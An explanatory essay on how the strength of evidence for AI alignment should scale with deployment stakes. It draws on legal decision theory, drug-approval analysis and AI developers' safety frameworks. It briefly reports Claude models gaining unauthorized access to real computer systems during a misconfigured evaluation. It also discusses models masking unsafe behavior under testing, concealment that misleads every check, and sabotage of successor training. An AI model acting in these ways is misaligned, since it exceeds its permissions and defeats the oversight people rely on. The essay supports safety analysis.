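# How much evidence of alignment a deployment decision should require as the stakes rise

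## The decision and the evidence available for it

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the ends that its developers and users intend, by means they would accept. A misaligned model tends to pursue ends or use means that they did not intend and would reject. Developers cannot find such tendencies by reading a model's code, because the tendencies arise in training. So before a company trains a more capable model further, puts it to work or sells access to it, someone has to judge from indirect evidence whether the model is aligned well enough for that step. The usual principle is that the evidence should be stronger where a mistake would do more harm, but there is far less agreement on how much stronger it should be and who has to supply it.

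### The decision points

A developer faces this question at least three times with each model. During a training run, the developer decides whether to continue or stop. Once the model is usable, the developer decides whether to deploy it internally, for work such as writing code or running experiments. The third decision is whether to release the model to outside users.

When the concern is misalignment, deploying a model internally may be more dangerous than releasing it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its voluntary safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that the near-term danger of catastrophic sabotage lies mostly inside AI companies. A model at work there could manipulate both the training of its successors and the evidence people use to judge their safety.

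Under the same policy, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development or deployment. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The two executives need their approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to the existing risk from other developers' models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also describes a separate review before internal deployment. The public may learn later still, because the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after recognizing that a model in internal use poses much greater misalignment risk than any model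 it has publicly analyzed.

Outsiders mostly have an advisory role in deployment decisions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's reasoning for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but they had no power to stop a deployment. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would go further, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies and limits on speed. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and one of the two people who now make the decision.

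A company can also pause at one decision point without pausing at the others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause on general release does not by itself halt training or in-house use, which each need their own justification.

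### What the evidence consists of

A model can be misaligned without having a hidden plan. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a security evaluation, reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one in a British government test, partly to the company's operational security. It also names two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

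Evidence about such tendencies comes in four main kinds.

- Behavioral tests place a model in constructed situations, some of which tempt it to cheat or deceive, and they can show how it acts there, though not whether it would act the same way if it did not suspect a test.
- Audits of a model's internals examine the computation inside the network, and they can turn up signs of deception, or of test recognition, that the model's answers leave out.
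- Records of monitored use can show what a model did in real work, on the tasks and with the access that people have given it so far.
- Proof of inability, usually from tests of skill, can show that a model could not do serious harm even if it tried, which makes its aims matter much less.

For some years, the case for deploying a model rested mainly on its inability to cause serious harm. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the abilities needed for harms such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were sufficient evidence. It added that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. Inability has since become harder to demonstrate. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the threshold in its policy for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this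 out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

As it becomes harder to prove what a model is unable to do, developers have to argue more from what it is inclined to do. For example, one of the central claims in the August *Risk Report* is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely". The claim rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training these models received, and the company's assessment of the finished models. Taken alone, each line leads Anthropic to rate such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining four moderate findings into a stronger one is reasonable if the four would fail for different reasons. Much of the added confidence would be lost if they shared a flaw, for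 example if a model were good enough at concealment to have misled every check.

### Burden, standard and ambiguity

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is not good enough. Suppose a landlord wants to keep a tenant's deposit because of a burn on the kitchen counter, and nobody photographed the counter when the tenant moved in. If the landlord has to prove that the tenant caused the burn, the tenant gets the deposit back. If the tenant has to prove that the burn was already there, the landlord keeps the deposit, even though the evidence is the same. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win. For example, a neighbor's recollection might meet a low standard, while a higher one might require a dated photograph.

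When evidence about an AI model is thin, the model is held back if the developer bears the burden of proof and released if the objectors do. Arguments about release often confuse this burden with the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be. Someone who demands "more evidence" may want a stricter standard, or may want the other side to lose when the evidence is inconclusive.

The burden matters most under ambiguity, when the evidence does not fix a single probability and reasonable estimates differ widely. Under ordinary risk, the probability is well established. A factory that has tested thousands of fuses may know quite precisely that one in fifty fails, and its managers can plan around that. Few such figures exist for alignment. AISI found that researchers strongly disagree about how likely severe risks from advanced AI are and how well particular safety methods work.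 Two competent reviewers could read the same test results, and one could put the chance of harmful misalignment at one in a thousand while the other put it at one in ten. Averaging their estimates would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

### Where the idea of matching evidence to stakes comes from

The idea is older than AI. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "in the role of"), gave it a form that philosophers of science still argue over. Rudner argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so to accept one is to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is an ethical question. He concludes that scientists make ethical judgments in doing science, whether or not they notice.

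Rudner compared two factory inspections, one testing the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, and the other testing the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. We would demand much more confidence about the drug, because a mistake there kills people. A statistician makes the same kind of judgment, less visibly, when picking a significance level, since the data can't settle whether to accept a 5 percent or a 1 percent risk of error. Rudner also asked what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic detonation would not set off an uncontrollable, spreading chain reaction, why they thought that probability was high enough, and whether anyone had consciously put the question in that form. The same three questions apply to a developer about to deploy a model.

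Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted the reasoning but rejected its first premise, arguing that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses at all. Suppose testing a sample of polio vaccine gives a definite probability that the whole lot is free of active virus. Whether that probability is high enough depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, which the hypothesis does not specify. A physician and a veterinarian could properly reach opposite decisions from the same figure, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all must fail one of them. Adopting the strictest standard that anyone might need does not help, because that standard is too strict for everyone whose stakes are lower. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and leave each user to decide.

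Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, which is consistent but leaves it unclear what a scientist does when writing the number down. Jeffrey considered the objection one of the strongest against the probabilistic view and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it, but denied that they could save Rudner's premise. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, later defended Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing that they cannot, for practical reasons, avoid such judgments when communicating their results. The same problem arises in AI evaluation, where someone who has to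 reduce hundreds of test transcripts to the words "somewhat unlikely" makes a choice, and readers of the summary may never learn what it was.

Even if Jeffrey is right that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept hypotheses, someone must still decide whether to release the model. Jeffrey gives the example of a person unsure whether the ice on a lake will hold. That person can bet on the ice and match the size of the bet to the strength of the belief, but a skater has no such freedom, since "one cannot arrange to fall in only part way in case the ice breaks". Release is more like skating. A company can lower the stakes by starting with a few customers or limiting what the model can access, but each stage still needs a yes or a no, and postponing the answer keeps the model back in the meantime. Jeffrey's proposal therefore moves the act of acceptance from the evaluator to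 the executive who signs, rather than eliminating it.

There may also be no single probability to report. Jeffrey noted that the most influential school of statisticians at the time held that in many cases no numerical probability can be justified. This did not mean that the reasonable degree of belief was zero or the same for every hypothesis. This is ambiguity as defined above, and the executive has to decide despite it.

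Jeffrey's argument implies that "the model is safe" is an incomplete finding until someone says for what. Evidence that is good enough for letting a model summarize documents may fall well short for letting it run experiments on its successor, so each decision point needs its own standard. Rudner advised being precise about the value judgments in an inquiry instead of making them unconsciously. For a developer, this means writing down, before the results arrive, how bad each kind of error would be, because decision theory can produce a cut-off probability only once those judgments are stated.

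### The principle in alignment research

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that the more severe and irreversible the failures a safety claim rules out, the more stringent the evidence for it should be, and calls this principle for alignment "evidence-proportionality". The standard is hard to meet for two reasons. First, alignment research has to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure, whereas most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, which takes only one success. Second, alignment depends on worst-case behavior, which a good average can conceal. Navaie adds that advanced models may mask unsafe behavior during evaluation, so even a pass warrants suspicion.

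The paper borrows the principle partly from aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie uses that figure only as an analogy and declines to set one for alignment. Aircraft engineers have accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and machines whose behavior changes little from year to year. Without these, any number for alignment would be falsely precise. Navaie instead scales researchers' duties with the stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic failure needs independent replication or a hostile attempt to break it. A claim that someone will use to justify deployment must meet all eight principles of a proposed code of research conduct, including full reporting, outside verification and a register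 of known unknowns.

Navaie seems right not to give a number, but the scheme puts requirements in order and doesn't define when a case is complete. Navaie also writes that any catastrophic failure rate above zero is presumed unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise, and concedes elsewhere that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system. Someone with a deadline can use the scheme to decide what kinds of evidence to ask for, but has to look elsewhere to decide when there is enough.

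Navaie's pilot study of ten papers gives some indication of how far published alignment research already meets such demands. Four of the papers were on training models from human feedback, three on adversarial testing and safety evaluation, two on the internal workings of networks and one on robustness. Nine discussed their own limitations in substance, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study (a deliberate attempt by others to break the result) of its central claim.

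Ten papers can show very little. With zero cases in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 27.8 percent, so the result is consistent with outsiders checking anywhere from none of the field's work to about a quarter of it. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed, and Navaie is also proposing a code that requires independent verification. The measure probably undercounts independent checks, because replications tend to come after publication, too late for the paper to cite them. Navaie lists the small sample and the single coder as caveats, and a study of at least 30 papers with two coders is in progress.

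In a separate audit in the same paper, Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers on a scale where 0 means absent, 1 partial and 2 fully met. Navaie describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every group, but the tabulated averages are 0 for the papers on adversarial testing and 0.75 or 1 for the other three groups. The criterion was broader than in the paper's other exercise, since a paper could also satisfy it by releasing materials designed for others to attack, with evidence that others had used them. The safest reading is that outside checks of published alignment claims are not routine, though how rare they are is still unknown. Neither exercise covers the unpublished evidence on which developers base most of their decisions.

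## Setting the tolerable probability from the costs of error

A decision-maker who has specified how bad each kind of error would be can use simple algebra to calculate a cut-off probability. Legal scholars derived the rule for juries and then for hazardous chemicals, and it applies to AI models with little change.

### From juries to chemicals

The legal scholar John Kaplan set out the rule for juries in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), and Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), goes through the derivation. A jury can make two mistakes. It can convict an innocent person, at a cost of *Di*, or acquit a guilty one, at a cost of *Dg*. Let *P* be the probability of guilt. Convicting is a mistake only if the defendant is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − *P*) × *Di*. The expected cost of acquitting is *P* × *Dg*. The jury should convict when acquitting has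 the higher expected cost, which works out as

*P* > 1 / (1 + *Dg*/*Di*)

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, any probability above one half is enough. That is the usual standard in civil cases, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Justice John Harlan reasoned similarly in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970), writing that the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors.

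Kaplan did not want judges to give juries a fixed figure such as 0.995. According to the lecture notes *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2012), one of his reasons was that the harm from a wrong verdict varies with the crime and even with the defendant. Ligertwood gives the example of a man on trial for burglary who may be behind a spate of burglaries, and who has a bad record, no job and no dependents. Acquitting him if he is guilty would be very harmful, and convicting him if he is innocent might seem to do little harm. The formula would then let the jury convict on slight evidence, which the criminal law has never allowed.

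Ligertwood thinks the formula is easier to apply in Australian civil cases, where some judges ask for stronger proof when a finding would have grave consequences. The judge could first set the standard of proof, as a question of law, and then weigh the facts, though Ligertwood doubts that one person can keep the two steps separate in practice. An executive who both chooses the cut-off and judges the test results has the same difficulty, which is another reason to set the cut-off in advance.

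Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, applied the same reasoning to chemical hazards and concluded that the standard of proof must vary with the hazard. Page's example is a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Ten million women take it, and each gets $30 of benefit beyond the cost of supplying the drug, for a total of $300 million. The drug may also cause birth defects. If it does, 1,000 victims will each suffer $1 million in damages, for a total of $1 billion. If the probability that the drug is harmful is *p*, the expected harm from selling it is *p* × $1 billion, which exceeds the benefit once *p* passes 0.3. Above that point a court should find the manufacturer liable, which discourages companies from selling similar drugs.

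A court that followed the ordinary civil standard would rule against the manufacturer only if *p* exceeded 0.5. At *p* = 0.45 it would clear the manufacturer, and each drug with the same prospects would stay on sale at an expected net cost of $150 million.

Page argues that the 50 percent standard appeals to people because they confuse private costs with social costs. Suppose one mother sues a drug's manufacturer for $1 million. Wrongly rejecting her claim costs her $1 million, and wrongly upholding it costs the manufacturer the same amount. These equal private costs only determine who pays for a harm that has already happened. The social cost comes from what manufacturers do after the verdict. If the court wrongly condemns a harmless drug, society loses $300 million of relief. If it wrongly clears a harmful one, society suffers $1 billion of harm but still gets the relief, for a net cost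 of $700 million. Kaplan's formula, with 700 for *Dg* and 300 for *Di*, gives 0.3 again.

A threshold below one half also changes which mistakes are common. Page imagines 1,000 cases with the same costs as the nausea drug. The probability of harm is 0.1 in 300 of them, 0.4 in 500, and 0.8 in 200. A court that restricts drugs above 0.3 should expect to let through 30 harmful drugs and restrict 340 harmless ones. The imbalance grows at lower thresholds. Suppose a developer tolerates a 0.1 percent chance of harmful misalignment and holds back a series of models that each have a 1 percent chance. If its estimates are accurate, about 99 in 100 of those delays will turn out to have been unnecessary. A long run of unnecessary delays is therefore weak evidence that the standard was too strict.

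### The rule for a model

Page's drug relieves nausea whether or not it causes birth defects. With a misaligned model, it is safer to assume that the harm wipes out the benefit. Let *B* be the benefit of deploying an aligned model now, *L* the loss if the model is misaligned, and *p* the probability of misalignment that would cause that loss. Both amounts are relative to not deploying. The expected benefit is (1 − *p*) × *B* and the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Deploying has the better expected outcome only when

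*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the tolerable probability, and it depends only on the stakes ratio, *L*/*B*. *L* must be the net loss, like Page's $700 million. Using the full $1 billion would give a threshold of 23 percent instead of 30, though this error hardly matters when the loss is thousands of times the benefit.

The table gives the tolerable probability for three stakes ratios. Its last two columns show how strong the evidence must be, measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a test result is if the model is aligned than if it is misaligned.

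| Stakes ratio (*L*/*B*) | Tolerable probability of harmful misalignment | Likelihood ratio needed if the chance was 50% before testing | Likelihood ratio needed if the chance was 10% before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 9% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 | 111 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | about 111,000 |

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out what a developer's tolerance for risk implies about the loss and the benefit. A developer that would deploy at a 1 percent chance of harmful misalignment is acting as if the loss were no more than 99 times the benefit. A reviewer who can't get the developer to estimate the loss and benefit can ask whether it believes the ratio is that low.

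When a model could do several kinds of harm, the expected losses add up. Suppose deployment is worth $1 billion, with a 5 percent chance of a $10 billion loss and a 0.05 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss. Each risk is below its own threshold in the table, so a company that checked them separately would approve deployment. But their combined expected loss is $1 billion, which exceeds the expected benefit of about $950 million, so the model should not be deployed.

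The tolerable probability also depends on whether the costs and benefits counted are private or social, a distinction Page draws. Suppose an early release is worth $5 billion to the developer and $20 billion to society, because customers get more from the model than they pay for it. Suppose a misaligned model would do $50 trillion of damage, but the company can lose only what it is worth, say $500 billion. On the company's figures, the stakes ratio is 100 and the tolerable probability is about 1 percent. On society's figures, the ratio is 2,500 and the tolerable probability is 0.04 percent. The company's tolerable probability could instead be lower than society's for a product whose benefits go mostly to customers and whose harms fall mostly on the company. For catastrophic harms, it is usually higher, because the company's losses are limited to what it is worth.

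*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. In its model, accepting a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to state whose benefits and losses it counts.

Page also considered a court that is unsure of its own probability estimate. Similarly, an executive might think it 60 percent likely that the chance of harmful misalignment is 1 in 10,000 and 40 percent likely that it is 1 in 100. If the tolerable probability is 0.1 percent, the model more likely than not meets the standard. But the probability-weighted average is about 0.4 percent, four times the tolerable level, and minimizing expected cost requires using the average. Page warned that the "more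 likely than not" test tends to be too lax when a harm is severe but improbable, because a small estimate can fall only slightly but could rise a lot. Disagreement between several reviewers is a harder problem, since they may not agree on how to weight their estimates.

### How much stronger the evidence must be

The last two columns of the table come from rewriting the rule in odds. A 10 percent chance of misalignment is the same as odds of 1 to 9. In these terms, the developer should deploy only if the odds of misalignment are below *B*/*L*. Bayes' theorem says how evidence changes the odds: the odds of alignment after a test equal the odds before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. It follows that the developer should deploy only when

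likelihood ratio > (*L*/*B*) × (prior odds of misalignment)

For a fixed prior, the required strength of evidence is proportional to the stakes ratio. If the ratio rises tenfold, the developer needs evidence ten times as strong. One more independent result could supply this if it is ten times as probable from an aligned model as from a misaligned one.

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives an equivalent formula for official decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a nuclear plant, approving a drug or permitting a merger. One of Kaplow's medical examples shows how much the prior can matter. A patient has a one in five chance of having a fatal condition. Treatment would save a patient who has the condition, and the harm of treating a healthy patient is only a hundredth of that benefit. Treatment is clearly right even though the test results are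 worthless, with a likelihood ratio of 1. By the same logic, a developer whose tests can't distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones still has to decide based on the prior and how bad each kind of error would be.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the odds form to adversarial testing of AI models. Its example is a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator then needs test results that are 100 times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one. This requires at least 915 tests with no failures if an unsafe model does harm at a rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The paper describes the first figure as comfortably within reach of existing practice and the last as out of reach. A stakes ratio of 100 is low for a model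 that could do catastrophic harm, so clean test runs alone will rarely be enough to justify deploying one.

### An application to drug trials

Drug regulators also have to weigh a harmful approval against a harmful delay, and researchers have worked out what the rule would imply for them. The usual statistical threshold for approving a drug in the United States lets through 2.5 percent of ineffective drugs, however serious the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the rate that would minimize the expected cost to patients. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.)

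An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), gives the method in detail. It scores the harm from each kind of error from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects without benefit. Montazerhodjat and Lo set this harm at 0.07 per patient for every drug, using national data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, so that harm is the disease's severity, which they estimate from deaths and years lived with disability. They assume even odds that a new drug works. They also count the harm from delay, because every patient added to a trial postpones an effective drug for everyone waiting for it.

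| Disease | Severity | Best rate of approving ineffective drugs | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The final version gives optimal thresholds of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The conventional 2.5 percent is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that a typical trial, with the 2.5 percent threshold and a 90 percent chance of detecting an effective drug, would be optimal for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. All 25 diseases they studied are more severe than that.

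These percentages give the chance that an ineffective drug would pass the trial, whereas a tolerable probability is a limit on the chance that a particular drug is ineffective, given its results. With the severity of the disease as *B* and 0.07 as *L*, *B*/(*B* + *L*) gives tolerable probabilities of about 91 percent for pancreatic cancer and 42 percent for prostate cancer. On these assumptions, a drug for pancreatic cancer is worth approving even if it probably doesn't work, because the patients have so little to lose. AI developers can also confuse the two kinds of probability. If a set of tests would catch 97.5 percent of misaligned models, a model that passes doesn't necessarily have a 2.5 percent chance of being misaligned.

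The inputs are rough, since one figure for side effects covers every drug and the even prior odds are a convention. The stakes are also much more balanced than they may be for AI. Across the 25 diseases, the harm from wrongly approving a drug ranges from about a tenth of the harm from wrongly rejecting one to a little under twice as much. So the analysis is good evidence that the method is workable where the data exist, but it is no guide to the right number for an AI model. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) have since applied the method to medical devices in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*.

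### When higher stakes do not raise the standard

The drug figures also show that high stakes can justify a looser standard. Pancreatic cancer is the most serious disease in the table, and it has the highest tolerable error rate. The standard depends on the stakes ratio, which need not rise with the stakes. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, criticizes the English judge Lord Denning for endorsing the view that proof should be clearer in proportion to the enormity of the crime. Greater harm on one side does call for a different threshold, but multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor does not. If a new AI model could do ten times as much harm as the last one and ten times as much good, its tolerable probability is the same.

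The benefits of deployment may well grow with capability. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) show that handing a decision to even a significantly misaligned AI system can be the best choice if the system is accurate enough or can do enough that people can't. Their result applies to particular contexts, so it doesn't justify general release.

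However, *B* is the benefit of deploying now, which is usually much smaller than the model's total benefit over its lifetime. If a model would produce $12 billion of value a year and three months of further testing would settle the doubts about it, waiting costs about $3 billion. Page likewise counts only the nausea drug's benefit over the next best treatment, and for a new AI model the next best option is often the previous model. Some losses from misalignment would be permanent, so for a short delay the ratio probably does rise once a model can cause irreversible harm. The argument is weaker if nobody can say what the delay would reveal. A delay with no planned end could forfeit the model's whole benefit, and *B* should then include all of it.

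### Losses without a limit

As *L* grows and *B* stays fixed, the tolerable probability falls toward zero. If the loss is infinite, no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. Nobody can prove that a model has exactly zero chance of causing a catastrophe, so the rule would then forbid every deployment, even that of a spelling checker that could cause human extinction only through some far-fetched chain of events.

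One reply is that real losses are finite. If each life is worth $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people come to $80 quadrillion. Against a benefit of $10 billion, the stakes ratio is 8 million, so the threshold is about 1 in 8 million rather than zero. A very low threshold is not absurd in itself, and Kaplow accepts that even a small probability of disaster may justify refusing a license for a nuclear plant. This reply keeps the rule coherent but doesn't make it much easier to use, because no developer could show by testing that a powerful model meets a standard of 1 in 8 million, and the ratio is higher still for anyone who also counts future generations.

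Waiting can be dangerous too. Let *p* now be the chance of catastrophe if a developer deploys, and *q* the chance if it waits, perhaps because a less careful rival goes first. Deploying has the better expected outcome when

(1 − *p*) × *B* + (*q* − *p*) × *L* > 0

When *L* is enormous, the first term hardly matters and the rule is effectively to choose the option with the lower chance of catastrophe, so it no longer forbids everything. Its weak point is *q*, which is very hard to estimate and which a company that wants to deploy has a strong incentive to overstate.

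In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives much more weight to the danger of waiting. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Suppose a person expects 40 more years of life without it and 400 years if it goes well. Then *B* is 360 years, *L* is 40, and the tolerable probability of catastrophe is 90 percent. Bostrom's own models are more elaborate, but they also suggest that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

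That conclusion depends on counting only people who already exist. In his post presenting *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the paper leaves out the impersonal view, on which the main aim is to minimize the risk of extinction, and that other factors would matter to an overall judgment. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström rejects the paper's case for moving fast and calls such acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Both positions are compatible with the formula. They differ largely over what belongs in *L*, which no test of a model can settle.

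The loss *L* from a misaligned model depends on how people deploy it. A spelling checker with no access to other systems can't do much damage, whatever its aims. Limits on access and a small first release lower the worst plausible loss, and so raise the probability of misalignment a developer can tolerate. This only works if the limits would hold against a misaligned model, so the developer also needs evidence that they would.

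### How the rule changes what developers build

The *B*/(*B* + *L*) rule assumes the model is already finished. Kaplow objects that an optimal rule also depends on how people change their behavior in anticipation of it. An official deciding on a license should consider the prior odds and how bad each error would be. But a verdict on a past act matters mostly for what it leads other people to expect. If courts require less evidence for liability, they deter more harmful acts but also discourage some harmless acts that look similar, which Kaplow calls chilling. The best standard balances deterrence against chilling, and its formula does not include the prior probability that a defendant did wrong.

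Suppose, using Kaplow's illustrative numbers, that a slightly lower standard raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. The people it deters would each have gained about 105 from an act that does 300 of harm, so society gains about 195 from each act deterred. The expected penalty for a harmless act rises from 10 to 12, and each harmless act that people give up was worth about 11 to them. The lower standard is then worthwhile unless people give up about 18 or more harmless acts for every harmful one it deters. This calculation does not depend on how likely it is that the particular defendant is guilty.

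Developers who know that a deployment standard will require strong evidence may choose training methods whose results are easier to check, and start testing earlier. They may also abandon useful models whose alignment is hard to demonstrate, or use them only internally if the standard covers only release. And if a bad test result can block a release but a missing one can't, the easiest way to avoid a block is to run fewer tests.

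These responses also affect the prior. A lax standard makes careless training more attractive, so over time a model that comes up for a decision is more likely to be misaligned, and the same test result leaves more doubt about it. A tenfold rise in the stakes ratio calls for exactly ten times stronger evidence only if the prior stays fixed.

Kaplow treats drug approval as a mixed case because it determines what companies may sell and also influences what they choose to research. For mixed cases he recommends a weighted average of the two calculations, though he admits the facts about deterrence and chilling are hard to establish. AI deployment is also a mixed case. An executive with a finished model can't change how the company trained it, so *B*/(*B* + *L*) is the better guide to whether to deploy it. Someone writing a standing policy or a law also has to predict what developers will build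 and test once they know the standard.

The same objection applies to the drug-trial figures, which assume even odds that a new drug works. If the FDA approved 28 percent of ineffective drugs for pancreatic cancer, companies would have more reason to take weak candidates to trial. The odds that a new drug works would then fall, and 28 percent would no longer be the best rate.

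## Choosing who must prove what

The tolerable probability determines how strong the evidence about a model must be, but not who has to supply it or what happens to the model if nobody can. Lawmakers and judges have settled these two questions in quite different ways for chemicals, drugs, mergers and accusations of wrongdoing.

### When the objector must prove danger

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, but nobody had good data on exposures as low as 10 parts per million. OSHA's policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that employers could feasibly meet. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit in the *Benzene* case. The lead opinion put the burden on OSHA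 to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. OSHA had made no such finding, so the old limit stayed in force.

The justices behind that opinion worried that OSHA's reasoning would let it impose enormous costs for little visible benefit, because employers use thousands of known or suspected carcinogens. They also noted that Congress sometimes makes industry prove that a substance is safe, but had not done so in this law.

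OSHA could meet its burden without an exact probability or anything close to scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions that risked protecting workers too much rather than too little, as long as reputable scientists supported them. It could also require medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, and tighten the limit if the results were bad.

OSHA may have lost because it would not estimate the risk. An industry witness testified that current exposures would cause at most two deaths among about 30,000 workers every six years. OSHA refused to rely on that figure but offered none of its own. Over a 45-year working life, the witness's figure comes to about 1 death per 2,000 workers. That is not far from 1 in 1,000, the lead opinion's example of a risk that a reasonable person might call significant. In 1987 OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million, this time supported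 by a quantitative risk assessment.

When evidence is missing under this rule, the people exposed to the hazard bear the consequences. According to a later court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice, all the medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills had biological effects similar to those of dust in cotton textile mills. They recommended medical surveillance of the workers, partly to find out how large the risk was. But the government, applying *Benzene*, found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify lower exposure limits.

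Anyone objecting to an AI model would be in a weaker position than OSHA. Outsiders can measure benzene in a factory and count cases of leukemia, but they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. If objectors had to prove danger, a developer could keep its release on schedule by sharing less.

### When the producer must prove safety

A 1938 US law required companies to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, off the US market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and added a requirement that companies provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug works. Since then, a new drug has stayed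 off the market until the FDA approves it, so a company whose trials are inconclusive can't sell its drug.

The default is different at other stages. A company can start testing a drug on people 30 days after applying to the FDA, unless the agency orders a hold. Trials expose relatively few people, under observation, so the agency's silence can reasonably count as permission. The burden of proof can also return to the company after approval. The FDA may withdraw a drug when new evidence means it is no longer shown to be safe, which is easier than proving the drug is dangerous.

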